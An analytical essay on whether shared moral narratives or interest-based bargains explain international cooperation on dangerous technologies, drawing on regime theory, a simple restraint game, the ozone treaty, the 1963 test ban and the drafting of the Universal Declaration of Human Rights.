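# Do shared moral narratives help nations cooperate on governing dangerous technologies?

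## The claim and how it can be tested

International cooperation on dangerous technologies means that states try to agree on limits to what each of them builds, sells or uses. Governments have tried this with nuclear and chemical weapons, gases that thin the ozone layer, human cloning and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Efforts that last usually develop into what political scientists call a regime, the set of rules, bodies and expectations that govern one subject between states. No world government enforces these rules, and states can refuse to sign or cheat after signing, so researchers have to explain why governments join regimes and why they keep to them afterwards.

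One explanation for why governments jointly restrain a dangerous technology is that people in their countries have come to accept a shared moral narrative. They believe the same story about what the danger is, who is responsible for it and why it is wrong to let it happen. Some writers call for a unifying worldview, a broader agreement on values and the reasons behind them. The rival explanation is an interest-based bargain, which each party keeps because it considers itself better off doing so, whatever the others believe.

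"Cooperation needs shared values" can mean several things, each tested differently. The necessity claim is that nations cannot govern a dangerous technology together unless they share a worldview. One lasting agreement between governments with hostile worldviews is enough to refute it. The sufficiency claim is that a shared worldview produces cooperation. A group of like-minded states that never agree, or that agree and then cheat, would refute it. The helping claim is only that a shared narrative makes cooperation more likely. It is the safest of the three to hold and the hardest to test, because no single case can refute it.

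### The case for shared stories

Humans are the only mammals that cooperate with large numbers of strangers. In *Are we living in a post-truth era?*, the historian Yuval Harari (2018) attributes this to fiction. He argues that only humans can invent a story, spread it and get millions to believe it, and that people who believe the same fictions obey the same laws. This comes close to making both the necessity claim and the sufficiency claim about humans as a species.

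Harari also argues that myths and conventions differ less than they seem to. The objection is that societies could drop myths and run everything on conventions, since money is a mere convention and binds strangers together better than any holy book. He replies that people handed a dollar bill rarely stop to think that it has value only because others accept it. They see a valuable thing, much as a believer sees a sacred book.

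This is hard to apply to relations between states, because most of Harari's stories bind a group, sometimes against another group. He writes that each nation made its own mythology, and one of his examples is the rumour of ritual murder in Lincoln in 1255, which ended in the execution of nineteen Jews. Money does cross borders, but people who agree on nothing else can use it because each expects the next person to accept it. If treaties work the same way, states need matching expectations but can keep their own worldviews.

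*Without Shared Values and Goals, Tech Regulations Won't Work*, an essay in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, applies the claim to technology. It questions regulatory harmonisation, the practice of aligning rules across countries. It argues that rules are a means to an end, so governments should agree on the end before they write the rules. Otherwise, it says, countries copy one another's laws without their spirit, and companies follow the letter of the law while working against its purpose. Worse, a rising power might adopt foreign rules to win trade and investment, then drop them once it is big enough not to care. The essay's positive examples are Switzerland, where the cantons do most of the regulating and people more easily share goals, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which all the member states adopted.

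This worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The essay's main example of failed rules is banking, where bankers hid risks off their balance sheets. Bankers and their regulators often live in the same country and grew up with much the same public values, but they had different incentives. A rising power dropping its promises is also a problem of incentives, and a penalty for leaving might deal with it as well as a common philosophy would. The EU's agreement on the Digital Services Act does not show what shared goals can do alone, because EU members also share a court and a single market.

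### The case for bargains

The opposing argument draws heavily on the political scientist Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), which begins by distinguishing cooperation from harmony. In harmony, the policies each government prefers happen to help the others reach their goals, so nobody has to adjust. Cooperation occurs when policies conflict, or might, and governments adjust them to suit one another. Because cooperation starts from disagreement, a theory that requires the disagreement to end first has the order wrong.

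Keohane gives two illustrations that count against the sufficiency claim. The first, from Rousseau, is that two countries, each faithfully following the common good of its own people, would still come into conflict, because what is good for all the citizens of one is a partial interest from the standpoint of the other. The second is *Romeo and Juliet*, in which the lovers want exactly the same thing but die because a friar fails to deliver a letter.

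Keohane treats regimes chiefly as arrangements that self-interested states make, and their rules can change behaviour even if they embody no common ideals. He deliberately defines a norm as a standard of behaviour, whether a government adopts it from self-interest or for some other reason. If norms had to be moral, a regime based on self-interest would be a contradiction in terms. Under this definition, the fact that a regime has norms doesn't show that its members have moral motives. His cases come from trade, money and oil. A state that gets cheated on tariffs loses some money and can retaliate the next year. With weapons the first loss may be much worse, so the theory needs separate evidence there.

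Ngaire Woods, an Oxford professor of global economic governance, draws the policy conclusion in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Does international cooperation require shared values?* (2018). Writing just after a badly divided G7 summit, she calls it "folly" for European powers to rely on shared values, because they are unlikely to convert China, Russia or the Trump administration to their worldview. She argues that they should instead work out their long-term strategic interests, see where these overlap with other countries' and build ways of accommodating one another. This is advice to governments, and she gives no examples of bargains that held. Her discussion of tariffs also weakens her case, because it shows that overlapping interests do not produce cooperation if leaders don't see them or don't act on them. She cites forecasts that American tariffs on steel and aluminium would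 destroy sixteen jobs for every one they saved, and concludes that the tariffs serve nobody's long-term interest, but the government imposed them anyway.

### Power, interest and ideas

Behind this quarrel stand three families of explanation, which Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000), in *Integrating theories of international regimes*, set side by side.

Realists explain regimes by power. Some argue that regimes need a dominant state to set them up and enforce them. Realists also argue that states watch relative gains, meaning who gains more, because a partner may later become an enemy. A government may therefore turn down a deal that would benefit it if its rival would benefit more.

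Neoliberals such as Keohane (the term here is unrelated to free-market politics) explain regimes by states' interests. States care about their own gains and often miss deals that would benefit everyone, because each fears that the others will cheat. A regime helps by making states' behaviour visible and turning a single deal into a long series, so a state that breaks its word today loses out later.

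Cognitivists explain international regimes by ideas. Weak cognitivists study beliefs about cause and effect, such as what a gas does to the atmosphere, while strong cognitivists study norms and identities. Strong cognitivists describe a government as something like the holder of a role, which considers what is appropriate before what is in its interest. Moral narratives belong mainly to strong cognitivism, but any story about a danger also makes factual claims, and those claims may be what leads governments to cooperate.

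### Two states and one weapon

A small example shows why these families are hard to tell apart. Two states, A and B, can each build a dangerous weapon or hold back. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both build, each gets 2. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now subtract an amount, *m*, from the result of any state that builds. In the table, A's result comes first.

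| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − *m* |
| **A builds** | 4 − *m*, 0 | 2 − *m*, 2 − *m* |

When *m* is zero, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether B restrains (4 against 3) or builds (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so both build and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both restrained.

Raising *m* changes the game in two steps. Once *m* passes 1, A gets less than 3 by building while B restrains, so A prefers to restrain if it expects B to restrain. It still prefers to build if it expects B to build. This is an assurance game, in which both states may end up restraining or both may end up building. Once *m* passes 2, A does better by restraining whatever B does.

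If *m* is 1.5, it could represent moral shame, with ministers who could not live with the decision to build, voters who would throw them out, and scientists who refuse to do the work. It could also represent a trade penalty that other countries impose on anyone who builds. The arithmetic and the behaviour are the same in either case, so an observer who knows only that both states held back cannot tell which it was.

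The ozone treaty, which restricts trade with non-members, is the standard example of trade penalties of this sort. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), the economist Scott Barrett points out that nobody can enforce a treaty from above, so it has to enforce itself, and that sanctions on non-members can help it do so. With sanctions in place, each state prefers to join if enough others have joined, which is the pattern of an assurance game. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), Barrett argues more generally that a good treaty changes incentives so that cooperating is in states' interest, and that most treaties fail to change behaviour much.

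The necessity claim fails as a matter of logic, since a penalty can have the same effect as shame. It could still be true in practice, because governments may never agree on penalties that large unless they already share the story that justifies them. The sufficiency claim is much more demanding than its supporters usually notice. For moral cost alone to guarantee restraint, it would have to exceed 2 in at least one country and 1 in the other, and the second country would have to know how strongly the first one felt. If it is 1.5 in A and only 0.5 in B, B builds regardless, and A, expecting this, builds as well. If it is 2.5 in A and 0.5 in B, A holds back alone and gets 0. A strong moral cost in only one country is therefore not enough, but the two countries need not have the same reason for restraint. Shame of 1.5 in A and a penalty of 1.5 in B also make restraint possible on both sides.

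A realist would object that these payoffs leave out rivalry, and including it does change the result. Suppose *m* is still 1.5, but each government also values its lead over the other at more than a fifth of a point for every point of lead. Building alone then brings 2.5 points plus more than 0.5 for the 2.5-point lead. That total exceeds the 3 points from mutual restraint, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

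Even there, the two states can still cooperate if they face the same choice year after year. Take *m* at zero again, and suppose each state restrains until the other builds, then builds for good. A state that cheats gains one point this year (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later year (2 instead of 3). It gains nothing overall as long as each year counts for at least half as much as the year before it. This is reciprocity, and it works without a moral story. But each side has to find out when the other has cheated, and there has to be a next year, which a decisive weapon might not allow.

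### Settling what to expect

In the assurance game a narrative can do a second job. Suppose A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to A. Building is worth 4 − *m* with probability *p* and 2 − *m* otherwise, which comes to 2 + 2*p* − *m*. Restraint is the better choice when

*p* + *m* > 2.

A story can therefore change *m*, by making building less worthwhile, or *p*, by making each side more confident about the other. If *m* is 1.2, A has to be more than 80 per cent sure of B. If *m* is 1.8, more than 20 per cent is enough. If *m* is below 1, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence is enough because *p* cannot exceed 1. Speeches about common humanity then help only if they also make building less worthwhile.

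A story can affect *p* without being moral. Hasenclever and colleagues describe how the members of the European Community completed their internal market in the late 1980s. All of them stood to gain from freer trade, and there were several workable ways to achieve it. They chose mutual recognition, the principle that goods legal in one member state may be sold in the others, largely because a court ruling in the late 1970s had already drawn everyone's attention to it. Political scientists call such an idea a focal point, a solution that stands out enough for each party to expect the others to choose it.

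*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), a laboratory experiment, provides weak evidence of the same thing. Players contributed more to a common pot when the game was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "Community", and the difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected of one another. If names worked by making people feel more warmly toward each other, contributions should have been higher under "Community".

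### Do narratives make the interests?

Defenders of shared narratives have a good reply. They can say that the example starts from fixed numbers, but those numbers depend on people's ideas, since someone had to believe that building alone was worth 4.

Hasenclever and colleagues give the classic case. Mercantilists in the eighteenth century thought the world's wealth was fixed, so one country's gain from trade had to be another's loss, and countries had no reason to cooperate on trade. Liberal economists taught that trade could increase the world's total wealth. Governments that came to believe this found they had an interest in trade agreements.

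The same authors also discuss a case from the Cold War. Talks on cutting conventional forces in Europe began in 1973 and produced no agreement in more than a decade. A new round opened in March 1989 and produced a treaty by November 1990. In between, the Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped regarding capitalist states as inherently aggressive and had decided that a huge army made the country less safe, because it frightened the other side into arming. Some of this thinking came from Western peace researchers and supporters of arms control, through Soviet foreign policy institutes. But the Soviet economy was in crisis and nuclear weapons had made a giant land army less useful as a deterrent, so Gorbachev also had economic and military reasons to want a deal. The treaty also came with intrusive inspections, so the new ideas had not removed the fear of cheating.

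*Values and Multilateralism in World Politics*, an article on the crisis of international institutions, extends the reply by suggesting that interests may be one kind of value, the self-regarding kind. On this view, an alliance in which several governments share intelligence to keep their citizens safe rests on values, because safety is a value. Keohane concedes part of this. He writes that self-interest is "elastic and largely subjective", and that it depends on a government's fundamental values as well as on what it expects to happen.

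If the reply treats every interest as a value, then every bargain rests on values and no case could count against the claim. The reply also ignores the word "shared". Two governments that each want their own citizens to be safe have the same *kind* of value, but they may be planning to bomb each other. Evidence can still bear on the more modest claim that a new belief sometimes changes what governments want before they bargain. That belief may have no moral content, as in the trade example, where it is about how the world works. If A's generals conclude that building alone would provoke a war, the 4 in the table drops, just as it would under shame.

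### Four questions for the cases

In *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2013) argues that before crediting an idea with a decision, a scholar must show that the decision-makers held the idea, applied it to that choice, and got it from something other than their material circumstances. All three are hard to show. Politicians like to present selfish decisions as principled ones, in their memoirs as much as in their speeches. Much of an idea's influence is hard to observe because it happens in people's minds. People's ideas also often match their incentives. A conservative member of the US Congress usually has both conservative convictions and conservative voters, so either could explain a conservative vote.

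Jacobs recommends looking well beyond the moment of decision, at how beliefs and behaviour change over the years and how ideas pass between groups. That advice and the example above lead to four questions about agreements between states.

- **Order.** Did the narrative spread before the agreement or after it? A story that caught on afterwards cannot have caused the agreement, though it may have helped to keep it alive.
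- **Reasons.** Did the parties give the same reasons for joining? If they openly gave different ones, they managed without a shared narrative. If they gave the same ones, that is weaker evidence, since fine words cost little. Private records count for more.
- **Interests moved, narrative stayed.** When restraint became cheaper or dearer and the moral story did not change, did behaviour follow the price?
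- **Narrative moved, interests stayed.** When the story gained or lost its hold and the costs did not change, did behaviour follow the story?

The questions about movement are the most useful because they concern changes in one part of *m* while the other stays fixed, but they can still mislead. Suppose shame contributes 0.8 and a trade penalty 0.7. Together they total 1.5, and restraint is possible. Removing either one returns the states to a prisoner's dilemma, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two was responsible for the restraint. If each contributes 1.2 instead, restraint remains possible if only one is removed, and a careless observer who tested each in turn could conclude that neither mattered.

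A list of successful treaties cannot test the claim that a shared moral narrative is sufficient for cooperation, because only cases in which countries shared a narrative but produced no working treaty could refute it.

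## How a danger comes to be recognised

Some technical dangers are visible only to a few specialists, and governments rarely act on them until someone tells them. The ozone layer, a thin scattering of gas high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, and nobody can feel it getting thinner. In 1974 chemists calculated that spray cans and refrigerators might be destroying it. By 1986 governments were negotiating a treaty on the problem, although it had not yet been proved. Scholars have studied this case closely and still disagree about who persuaded governments to take the danger seriously.

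### From a calculation to a boycott

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) date from the 1930s. They are stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, so manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, plastic foam and many other products. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability made CFCs a threat to the ozone layer. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator on ozone, later explained their reasoning to the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Almost all other gases break down or get rained out in the lower atmosphere, but CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and stay there for decades, until radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Two other scientists had already worked out that free chlorine there would set off a chain reaction that destroys ozone.

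In September 1974 Rowland and Molina called for a boycott of aerosols containing CFCs, although ozone loss was still a prediction and nobody had measured any. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, includes a timeline that shows how quickly the idea caught on. An American environmental group petitioned for a ban in November. In February 1975 an episode of the sitcom *All in the Family* had CFCs destroying the ozone layer and killing everybody. By June the household products company S. C. Johnson had announced that it would stop using CFCs, and by August the makers of CFC-free sprays were running campaigns against their rivals' products. The United States did not ban most aerosol uses of CFCs until 1978, when much of the market had already moved away from them.

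The boycott was easy to join because, as Grundmann (2018) points out in *Ozone and climate governance*, roll-on deodorants and pump sprays already existed. Other uses of CFCs drew little public anger. Emissions levelled off for about a decade, but producers made up for the lost sales by promoting new uses in electronics and aerospace, and emissions rose fast again from 1985.

The American ban also led US producers to complain that their European competitors now had an unfair advantage. Grundmann thinks this may explain why those producers became more willing to accept international controls from 1986. If he is right, a public belief about ozone changed what an industry wanted, as defenders of shared narratives say can happen.

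### The hole

In May 1985 three British scientists, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40 per cent since the 1960s. Models had suggested that changes would stay small for at least another decade.

A NASA satellite had recorded the same collapse. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the software flagged very low readings as unreliable, but the NASA team noticed the pile of flagged data in 1984 and investigated. The only ground station they could check against, at the South Pole, was reporting much higher ozone. In 1986 the South Pole group announced that its figures were invalid because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. By this account, Benedick was not quite right when he told the Senate that nobody noticed the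 collapse because the computers automatically rejected readings that low.

The British graphs attracted little press coverage. Grevsmühl (2017), in *A visual history of the ozone hole*, credits NASA's maps with turning a local finding into a global threat. Each map combined about 140,000 satellite readings into a picture of the southern hemisphere, with contour lines and false colours. In November 1985 the *New York Times* printed a simplified version with a black patch over Antarctica and called it a "hole", a word Rowland had come up with some months earlier. The ozone actually thins every southern spring and then recovers, so the word is not strictly accurate. But it suggests damage that has already happened, whereas people had until then pictured a slow wearing-out.

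A moral narrative also needs someone to blame and a reason why the harm is wrong, and the maps offered neither. Grevsmühl notes that none of NASA's images included the pollutants or the places that emitted them. Campaigners and scientists filled part of the gap by warning about skin cancer and cataracts. According to Andersen and colleagues, some of whom worked on the treaty, the campaigners and scientists concentrated on these harms because the public responded to them most strongly. Assessments of the damage to crops, ecosystems and the immune system came much later.

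That choice left an opening for opponents, because people can protect their skin from the sun by covering up. Late in the negotiations, some officials in the Reagan administration claimed that cowboy hats and sunglasses would solve the problem, an argument that would have been harder to make about crop damage. Benedick recalls that the ensuing ridicule helped bring about President Reagan's personal decision to back strong controls.

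The science was still unsettled when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, in September 1987, so they acted without proof. Benedick testified that, at the time of the negotiations, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the mid-latitudes, where most people live. The few available readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had gone down. Most scientists treated the Antarctic hole as an anomaly, and in late 1985 unusual air currents and the solar cycle were still credible explanations for it. An expedition found high levels of chlorine over Antarctica, but it announced its first results about two weeks after the signing.

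### Who did the persuading?

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) credits an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards for testing those beliefs, underlying values and a policy goal. He interviewed more than thirty-five people and concluded that atmospheric scientists and concerned officials had supplied governments and manufacturers with information, won over individuals and in places taken control of decision-making channels. Most important, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. That changed the conditions under which every other government and firm had to decide.

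On this account, the experts' beliefs did not have to spread very far. Once Washington and DuPont had acted, others had reasons to follow whether or not they found the chemistry convincing. Many did not see the problem as theirs. Early in the negotiations, an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone discourses* (1994) that the epistemic community is only part of the explanation, because facts have to be framed before they point to a policy. Both sides in the ozone dispute could appeal to the same uncertainty. Several European governments with large chemical industries treated it as a reason to wait, whereas the US Congress had allowed regulators in 1977 to act against any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health by affecting the stratosphere. Litfin stresses the work of "knowledge brokers", intermediaries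 who interpret research for policymakers and choose what to emphasise. They drew attention to later generations as well as the next few years. That longer view is a strong argument for precaution when chemicals last for decades, because the damage continues long after there is evidence of it.

Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, doubts that the community existed when it was needed. In the early 1980s there were six separate reports on ozone science, and industry exploited their differences. A single international assessment appeared only in 1986. Before that, he argues, the campaign depended on a few scientists such as Rowland, whom many colleagues considered an extremist, and on a network of advocates who worked in public and across borders. He quotes the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang, who chaired the ozone talks, on how the American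 delegation used constant contact with the media to build expectations that would put pressure on the Europeans. American environmentalists were so effective in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

In Haas's account, experts agree among themselves and then mostly try to persuade officials and companies, while in Grundmann's, a minority of experts go to the public before their colleagues agree. The dates fit Grundmann's account better for the 1970s. Haas's case is stronger by 1986, when about 150 scientists had produced the joint assessment and governments could no longer pick whichever of six reports suited them. Benedick also supports Haas, calling a common body of data the "prerequisite" for a political solution, though he describes the science of the time as speculative. Both statements can be true if the scientists had agreed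 on what they knew and how uncertain it was, in which case someone still had to argue that the uncertainty was a reason to act.

West Germany is a difficult case for Grundmann because public alarm at home can hardly explain its push to eliminate CFCs. He counts only two reports in the German press in the weeks before the treaty, against eight in the *New York Times* alone. Schröder, in *How is the hole in the ozone layer?*, writes that the German public first grasped the danger when the magazine *Der Spiegel* put the hole on its cover in late November 1987, after the signing. (Grevsmühl dates a cover to August.) But Haas cites a *Nature* article from May 1987 that was already headed "West Germany Strives Toward CFC Elimination by 2000".

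Grundmann's later writing also weakens his own case. In 2002 he blamed the slow progress on climate change largely on scientists who had put consensus before advocacy, and he rejected the idea that climate was simply a bigger problem. By 2018 he was writing that the political challenge of climate change was larger "by several orders of magnitude". Five firms in four countries had dominated CFC production and cheap substitutes were becoming available, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost everything an industrial society does. If the cost of the remedy accounts for so much of the difference between the two cases, less of it can be due to advocacy.

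### Fallout and the test ban

Alarm over nuclear testing began with contaminated food. Bombs exploded in the open air scatter radioactive dust, or fallout, over great distances. Strontium-90 in fallout behaves chemically like calcium, so it can pass from grass into milk and from milk into children's bones. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records that in 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, and that scientists and the public began to protest as they learned of the danger. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, researchers in the Baby Tooth Survey found much more strontium-90 in the milk teeth of children born after large-scale nuclear testing began.

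Despite alarm about fallout, the test ban talks took more than eight years. An informal pause in testing ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests and the United States followed two weeks later. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* says that fear of fallout finally forced the governments to negotiate. History.com's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives much of the credit to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which had brought the superpowers close to war. The timing suggests that the crisis mattered, since people had already been afraid of fallout for years.

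In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave up his demand that a test ban treaty also cover underground tests. Negotiators then reached agreement in twelve days, according to *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*. The Partial Test Ban Treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits them underground, provided that no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory.

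That condition fits the public's fear almost exactly. People had worried about fallout in their milk, and the treaty kept most of it out, but weapons development continued. *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, describes American and Soviet testing as continuing "unabated" underground, while public pressure for a complete ban weakened because the most visible sign of the arms race had gone. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, calls the treaty a public health success but also sees in it a "deeper failure" to reach the comprehensive ban that supporters wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. A story about fallout could help to get rid of it, but ending the tests would have required a story about the bombs themselves or a different bargain.

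Underground tests were also left out because they were harder to check. States could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check for underground ones, and Moscow resisted. Fear of fallout and the difficulty of checking were both reasons for a treaty that banned tests in the air but allowed them underground, so we cannot tell from its terms which mattered more. The fear does help to explain why the public went quiet afterwards.

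France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. They had the same evidence about strontium-90 as everyone else, but they were at the beginning of their weapons programmes. Stopping would have set them back more than it did the nuclear powers that signed, which had already done years of atmospheric tests.

### Shocks that led to no treaty

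People who worry about artificial intelligence sometimes hope for a "warning shot", an event bad enough to make a larger danger believable without being the final catastrophe. The obvious precedent is Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across much of Europe. Within five months governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries.

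Other shocks produced much less. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States tightened its own rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency later began offering voluntary safety reviews, but no treaty followed. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. Covid-19 spread to nearly every country and killed millions of people. The pandemic agreement that followed in 2025 took more than three years to negotiate, gives nobody direct power to enforce it and does not include the United States.

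The size of a shock evidently does not reliably predict what governments will sign. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, investigators could trace it to one reactor, and the accident revealed that the Soviet Union had no binding legal duty to warn its neighbours. An agency that included both Cold War blocs was ready to draft agreements. At Three Mile Island, very little radiation escaped, and American regulators could deal with the failures themselves. Covid-19 did cross borders, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments quarrelled over the virus's origin and competed for vaccines. These differences are a plausible explanation for the outcomes, but it is easy to find conditions that fit a handful of famous cases once their outcomes are known.

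The Chernobyl conventions also required little of states. They obliged states to report accidents and set up a system for requesting help, but they didn't regulate the design or operation of reactors. States didn't adopt a separate convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. As with spray cans and atmospheric nuclear tests, governments first agreed to the measures that responded to the alarm and were easy to accept.

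Some of the diplomatic work on ozone came before the alarm over the Antarctic ozone hole. In March 1985, two months before the British team published its Antarctic readings, governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna that required no binding cuts in CFCs. When newspapers reported the hole that November, diplomats already had a treaty they could add limits to.

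## Agreeing on a text without agreeing on the reasons

Once governments recognise a danger, they have to find words that all of them can accept. The best-known case of opposed governments doing this is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948. It lists rights meant to hold for everyone in every country. The UN's 58 members included communist dictatorships, liberal democracies, colonial empires and Islamic monarchies. The official voting record, the United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948), lists 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. Honduras and Yemen did not vote.

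### The search for a world philosophy

The UN set up a Commission on Human Rights in 1946, with eighteen members and Eleanor Roosevelt, the widow of the wartime American president, as its chair. Nobody had settled where the moral principles for a universal list of rights should come from. Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first head of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, thought they should come from a unifying worldview. The anthropologist Mark Goodale writes in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) that Huxley believed the world would overcome its divisions only by developing a "world philosophy", and wanted UNESCO to oversee the growth of a "single world culture".

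In March and April 1947 UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires on the philosophical basis of human rights. It received about sixty replies, including ones from Gandhi and the composer Arnold Schoenberg. Some respondents rejected the premise. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce wrote that critics had already destroyed the theory of natural rights on which earlier declarations relied. Herbert Read, a British poet and art historian, doubted that rights existed "on the universal scale". That summer a committee of eight experts assessed the replies in Paris and sent its conclusions to Roosevelt's commission.

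The commission took up the report in December 1947, in a closed session. Most members did not know that UNESCO had been running a survey, and some were angry. The commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to send the report to member states or use it in the drafting.

Later writers gave UNESCO's work a much larger part. First Things' *Human Dignity, Human Rights* says the drafters of the Declaration adopted ideas that the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain had worked out at UNESCO. In the introduction to *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale recalls a political theorist telling him in 2005 that the survey had proved human rights to be present in all the world's cultures. That belief went back to a single book of replies, *Human Rights*, which UNESCO published in 1949 with an introduction by Maritain. Goodale searched archives in Paris, Chicago and Houston and found 22 more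 replies, along with several refusals. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, had declined because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. The essay on the Soviet view of rights turned out to be a paid commission. UNESCO's book did describe its contents as a selection, and it included thinkers who disagreed with its conclusions. But Goodale seems right that the survey could not have shown human rights to be universal.

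In *The Myth of Universality* (2018), Goodale traces how scholars rediscovered the survey in the late 1990s, when Asian politicians and postcolonial critics were attacking human rights as Western. The survey seemed a perfect answer to these critics. So the story that the world's philosophers had found a common basis for human rights became influential about fifty years after the vote, too late to have caused the agreement.

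Goodale's work weakens the case for citing the survey as proof of shared values. It supports the view that governments can manage without them, because the drafters went ahead without the philosophers' report. However, the commission's vote seems to have reflected annoyance about who was in charge rather than a considered rejection of philosophy. Ideas can also reach drafters without an official report. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, finds that Maritain's formal part in the drafting was slight but that he knew several of the main drafters.

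### Leaving out God and nature

Maritain gave the most famous explanation of the agreement. As the Catholic Herald recounts, his book *Man and the State* (1951) describes people of opposed ideologies who drew up a list of rights and said, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why." Others, such as the philosopher V. Bradley Lewis, say the line was Maritain's own reply to a question. The historian Samuel Moyn points out in the Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights* that Maritain was not directly involved in making the Declaration, so his remark is not a firsthand account of the negotiations.

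Maritain separated practical conclusions about how people should act from the doctrines they use to justify them. His own justification was natural law, the idea that human nature has purposes which reason can discover, and he was certain it was the only true one. But he thought he could still agree on the conclusions with people who were equally certain of a different justification.

The drafting of Article 1 shows delegates doing roughly what he described. The commission's draft stated that human beings are endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. A General Assembly committee reviewed the draft in the autumn of 1948. Brazil wanted the article to add that God had created human beings in his own image, and Belgium wanted to delete "by nature". P. C. Chang, the Chinese delegate, supported the deletion, arguing that believers could still find God in the article and that people with other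 views could accept it too. The committee cut the phrase, and Brazil withdrew its amendment. The final article states that human beings are endowed with reason and conscience but does not specify the source.

KBIA (2018), a public radio station in Missouri, describes the result as "thoroughly secular". The wording is secular, but the committee also dropped "nature", the foundation that many secular thinkers had relied on since the eighteenth century.

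The drafters did keep one kind of reason in the preamble, which refers to "barbarous acts which have outraged the conscience of mankind". Any reader in 1948 would have understood this as the crimes of the recent war. Delegates could accept this short moral narrative without agreeing about God, nature or property, but they still disagreed about the lesson of the war, as the abstentions show.

### Who abstained

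KBIA explains that South Africa abstained because its apartheid government could not accept a condemnation of racial discrimination. Saudi Arabia also abstained, as did six communist states: the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia (Soviet republics with their own UN seats), Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia.

*Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes the communist abstentions mainly to the view that the text did not go far enough. Yugoslavia had broken with Moscow that summer, but its delegate largely sided with the Soviet position. The United Nations' record of the *183rd plenary meeting* (1948) includes his complaint that the text treated man as an isolated individual. By his count, 20 of its 29 articles dealt with civil and political rights, which he considered illusory for people without the material means to use them. He also objected that nothing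 in it protected national minorities. He said fascism was beaten but still active, and a proper declaration would have denied fascists the use of democratic institutions.

The Soviet Union may have had a less principled motive. *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Soviet Law*, from ICLRS, a centre for the study of law and religion, reports that Soviet drafters cared more about absolute state sovereignty and blocking Western proposals than about rights. They proposed amendments to nearly every article and then abstained. A government can dislike both individualism and outside interference, and the speeches alone don't show which mattered more.

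Saudi Arabia's abstention is the most instructive because Egypt had the same complaints and voted yes. According to the encyclopedia entry, the Saudis objected mainly to equal marriage rights and to the right to change one's religion. The Egyptian delegate told the Assembly that Muslim countries restricted the marriage of Muslim women to men of other faiths, and that a right to change religion might encourage missionaries. He said he was stating these reservations openly because Egypt meant to apply the Declaration honestly. Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan, Syria and Turkey also voted yes. A government's religious tradition was therefore a poor predictor of its vote, even on articles that directly concerned that tradition.

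### Silence and overlap

Political theorists have two main accounts of how people can agree for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the first in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). In such an agreement, people accept a result, and perhaps some narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Sunstein had courts in mind, where two judges who disagree about the purpose of free speech can still agree that the police should release a particular protester. The judges offer no more theory than they need to decide the case, and if an abstract idea divides them, they look for something more specific. Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with a passage in which John Stuart Mill had already observed that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary aims.

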